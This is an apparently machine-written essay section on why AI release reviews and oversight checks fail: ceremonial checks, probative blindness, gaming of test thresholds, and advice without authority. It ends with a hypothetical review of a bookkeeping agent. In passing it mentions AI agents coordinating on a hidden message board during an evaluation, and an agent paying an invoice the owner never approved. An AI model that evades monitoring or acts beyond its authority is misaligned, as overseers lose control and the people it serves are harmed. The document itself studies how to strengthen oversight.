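Their argument is conceptual, and they did not test it on real overseers. *Don't blame me* (2026) offers some related evidence from a study involving a drone crash. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. If that holds in workplaces, overseers who lose power may also feel that they understand the situation less. Jarmak turns the four conditions into things an auditor can observe, such as how often reviewers accept the default when the queue is long.

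### Why organisations keep checks that change nothing

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explain why organisations often keep a check that never changes a decision, even though it takes up staff time. Laws, professions and public opinion define what a responsible organisation looks like, and an organisation that adopts the expected offices and procedures gains legitimacy and resources whether or not the procedures work. Having them also protects the organisation against claims of negligence.

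But the expected procedures often get in the way of the work. Refusing to adopt them would lose an organisation support, and admitting that they don't fit the work would discredit them. Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations tend to "decouple" them from the work, keeping the procedures in place while employees do what seems practical. Because inspection could expose the gap between procedure and practice, organisations keep it ceremonial and avoid collecting data on results. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates.

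This fits Cigna well, since a doctor's signature was enough to make a denial look reviewed. The theory also suggests that so few organisations know their own decision-change rate because the figure could embarrass them. Meyer and Rowan think the people involved usually act in good faith and may work harder because they believe in the procedures.

Auditing in Britain and North America has spread since the early 1980s from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. In *The Audit Society*, Power (1999) attributes this spread to political demands for accountability and control. Such demands may favour the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan describe, because an organisation can satisfy a demand for an audit by having one, even if nobody acts on the findings.

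A check can also stop covering how a tool is used without anyone intending it. Erpenbach's *Board Oversight of AI* describes companies that approve an AI tool as an aid to decisions and later find that staff defer to it, or that someone has started using a document summariser to rank applicants. The approval on file then covers a use that no longer exists. Erpenbach recommends that a major model update, a new supplier or a new link to other software be grounds for reopening the approval.

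Decoupling explains why a useless check survives, but not why intelligent people find it reassuring. Rae and Alexander (2017) address that question in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*. They call a safety activity "probatively blind" if it gives people more confidence than is justified by what it reveals about real problems. Their examples include the Boeing 787's lithium batteries. The battery manufacturer drove a nail through one cell, saw no fire, and concluded from this single documented test that a short circuit would not spread. Later analyses relied on that conclusion, and Boeing estimated that a cell would vent smoke less than once in ten billion flight hours. Two batteries failed within the first 52,000 flight hours. The manufacturer had also scanned every battery for defects and rejected fewer than 1%, but the scanner's resolution was too low to show the defects.

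Rae and Alexander distinguish probative blindness from cases in which people learn of a danger but don't respond effectively. GPT-4o's A/B test was close to probatively blind, because it reassured OpenAI about a model whose main fault it could not detect. The response to the alert of 27 June 2026 was ineffective, because the evaluation continued after the responders discovered the agents' message board.

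The two failures can reinforce each other, though. Rae and Alexander suggest that people look less hard for problems when they have no time or money to fix them, or when a finding would contradict earlier assurances. If so, taking away a reviewer's power to stop a project eventually makes the reviews worse. They present this cautiously as a hypothesis, since they studied only four accidents, with hindsight, and did not compare them with projects that went well.

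### Do hard thresholds invite gaming?

A threshold gives people an incentive to get a passing number. Rae and Alexander describe engineers who repeated a failed test until it passed or reinterpreted the result. On the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in 2010, workers tested whether the cement was sealing the well, and the pressure rose when it should have stayed at zero. They attributed the rise to a "bladder effect", repeated the test on a different pipe and accepted that result. The well blew out that day, killing 11 people.

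Repeated attempts alone can make a good test ineffective. If a faulty product passes 20% of the time, a team allowed five attempts has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of passing at least once.

But vague criteria invite the same behaviour. The crew could accept the final pressure test only by applying its criteria loosely, and investigators of the Boeing fires complained that the battery inspections lacked objective criteria. Someone who wants to launch can dispute an overall impression even more easily than a number. Gaming a threshold at least leaves evidence, such as four failed tests before the pass or a cluster of scores just under the limit.

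An organisation can reduce gaming by fixing the test's criteria and the number of attempts in advance, and by having people who don't benefit from a pass run it. It can also rule that failing blocks the launch but passing doesn't guarantee it, so that reviewers can still object to a product that barely passes. These steps don't help if the threshold is set on a bad measure, in which case an experienced tester's judgement may well be safer than the number.

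### Can advice work without authority?

Plenty of advice changes decisions even though nobody has to follow it. In the sepsis experiment, teams with a safety document caught 15 percentage points more of the cases, although the document gave no agent any new power and led to no more testing. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document made the agents more cautious in their own modules. At NASA, George Hardy was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but said that he would not launch against it.

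A fair objection to requiring a veto for every check is that advice that changes decisions is binding in the sense used here. Advisers can also influence decisions that are too small or too early for a formal review, and people may be more candid with them than with someone who can stop their project.

Persuasion tends to weaken as the stakes rise. Thiokol's managers withdrew their recommendation within hours of hearing how unwelcome it was. Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face breach, but the release schedule took priority. The safety document's benefit also varied from model to model when there was no safety lead alongside it. An organisation that relies on advice should therefore look at the occasions when following it would have required a major sacrifice. If the organisation followed the advice only when little had to be given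 up, the advice needs authority behind it in the other cases.

### A release review before and after repair

In a hypothetical case, a company's AI agent keeps the books for small firms and pays their invoices. In a trial, a new version finishes 94% of its jobs, up from 90%, and complaints fall by a fifth. A review board chaired by the head of product meets on the Thursday before a Monday launch. The board's safety report rates the risk as low because it is based on the number of complaints. An engineer mentions that the agent once paid an invoice the owner hadn't approved. The board lists this in the minutes for follow-up, and the company launches on Monday.

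The company could repair the review as follows:

| Condition | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Independent measure | Complaints | Unapproved payments in a test on 2,000 invoices kept out of training |
| Arrival in time | Two working days before launch | Ten working days before launch |
| Time and information | A summary, read in the meeting | Full test records, two days in advance |
| Stated action | "Follow up" | More than four unapproved payments block the release |
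| Stop authority | Nobody named | The head of payment controls, who reports to the finance chief |
| Missing evidence | The launch goes ahead | The launch waits |
| Waivers | None needed | The board's audit committee decides, and customers get a notice |
| Changes to the limit | Head of product | The audit committee, and only for versions not yet in testing |

Suppose the old version makes an unapproved payment on one invoice in 1,000 and the new one on six. The new version should make about 12 such payments in the test. If the errors are independent, it has less than a 1% chance of making four or fewer, so the review will almost certainly block it. The review would also needlessly delay a version as good as the old one about 5% of the time. A version that errs on three invoices in 1,000 would pass 29% of the time, and the company would need a larger test to catch it reliably.

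The company needed both the new test and the new authority. If it had appointed the head of payment controls but kept counting complaints, the report would still have rated the risk as low. If it had added the test but left the head of product in charge with no limit, the minutes would probably have listed 12 unapproved payments for follow-up instead of one.

The repaired review can still fail. The audit committee might approve every waiver, and the test would miss an agent that pays approved invoices into the wrong account. If a tester noticed the wrong payments, the head of payment controls could hold the release based on the tester's report alone while someone investigated. As far as OpenAI's published account shows, its testers had no one in April 2025 whose job was to act on such a report.
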